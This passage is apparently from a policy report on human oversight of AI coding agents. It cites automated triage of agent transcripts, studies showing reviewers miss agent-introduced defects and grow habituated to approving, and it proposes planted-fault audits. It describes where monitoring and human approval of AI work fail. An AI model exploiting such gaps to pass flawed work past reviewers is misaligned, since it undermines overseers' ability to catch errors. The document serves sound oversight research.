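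According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones reach a person. Nobody could read all 100,000, so some automatic sorting is unavoidable. But if the software consistently underrates one kind of misbehaviour, people will seldom see it. Reading another 50 flagged transcripts each week, chosen at random, would help. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained something serious, four weeks of random reading would have about an 87% chance of turning up at least one case.

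### Whether human approvers notice bad work

Sion and April leave the release decision to a person, and Koch does the same for the riskiest steps. Tan points out that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness", and the evidence on how people review agents' work supports this.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which 36 people were asked to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants still left the defect unresolved in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

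In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum, but often they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

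Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall failure rate depends on which defects the researchers chose. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Stronger programmers did better, but people who used AI agents more often did not, so an agency shouldn't assume that an integrator's staff review agents well just because they work with them every day.

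Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in public software projects over seven months. The approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while the average number of detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

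Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely reason that reviewers approved more and commented less. Better agents could also explain the change, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Their best evidence against that explanation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Some habituation seems likely, but the study can't show how much bad code reviewers approved. Even at the end, most reviews didn't result in approval, so "rubber-stamping" would be too strong a term.

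In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command, without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Half of all respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

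Quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless action, and the answers are self-reported. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much the developers used agents, so warning the integrator's staff about these problems probably won't be enough. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so an agency that asked for a record of those actions might find that many firms have none.

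The volume of AI-written code makes these problems worse. Human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A contractor in the same position can hire more reviewers, send them less code or let them read faster, and letting them read faster adds no immediate expense.

The benefits agency could test its reviewers the way Dissanayake and colleagues tested theirs. Each quarter it could plant 20 known faults in copies of the integrator's changes and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch eight, roughly the rate in the laboratory, the official will know that a clean review is weak evidence that a change has no faults.

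Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert. In the laboratory, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so this is weak evidence at best. Someone other than the agent that built the system also has to make sure that no planted fault reaches the live version.
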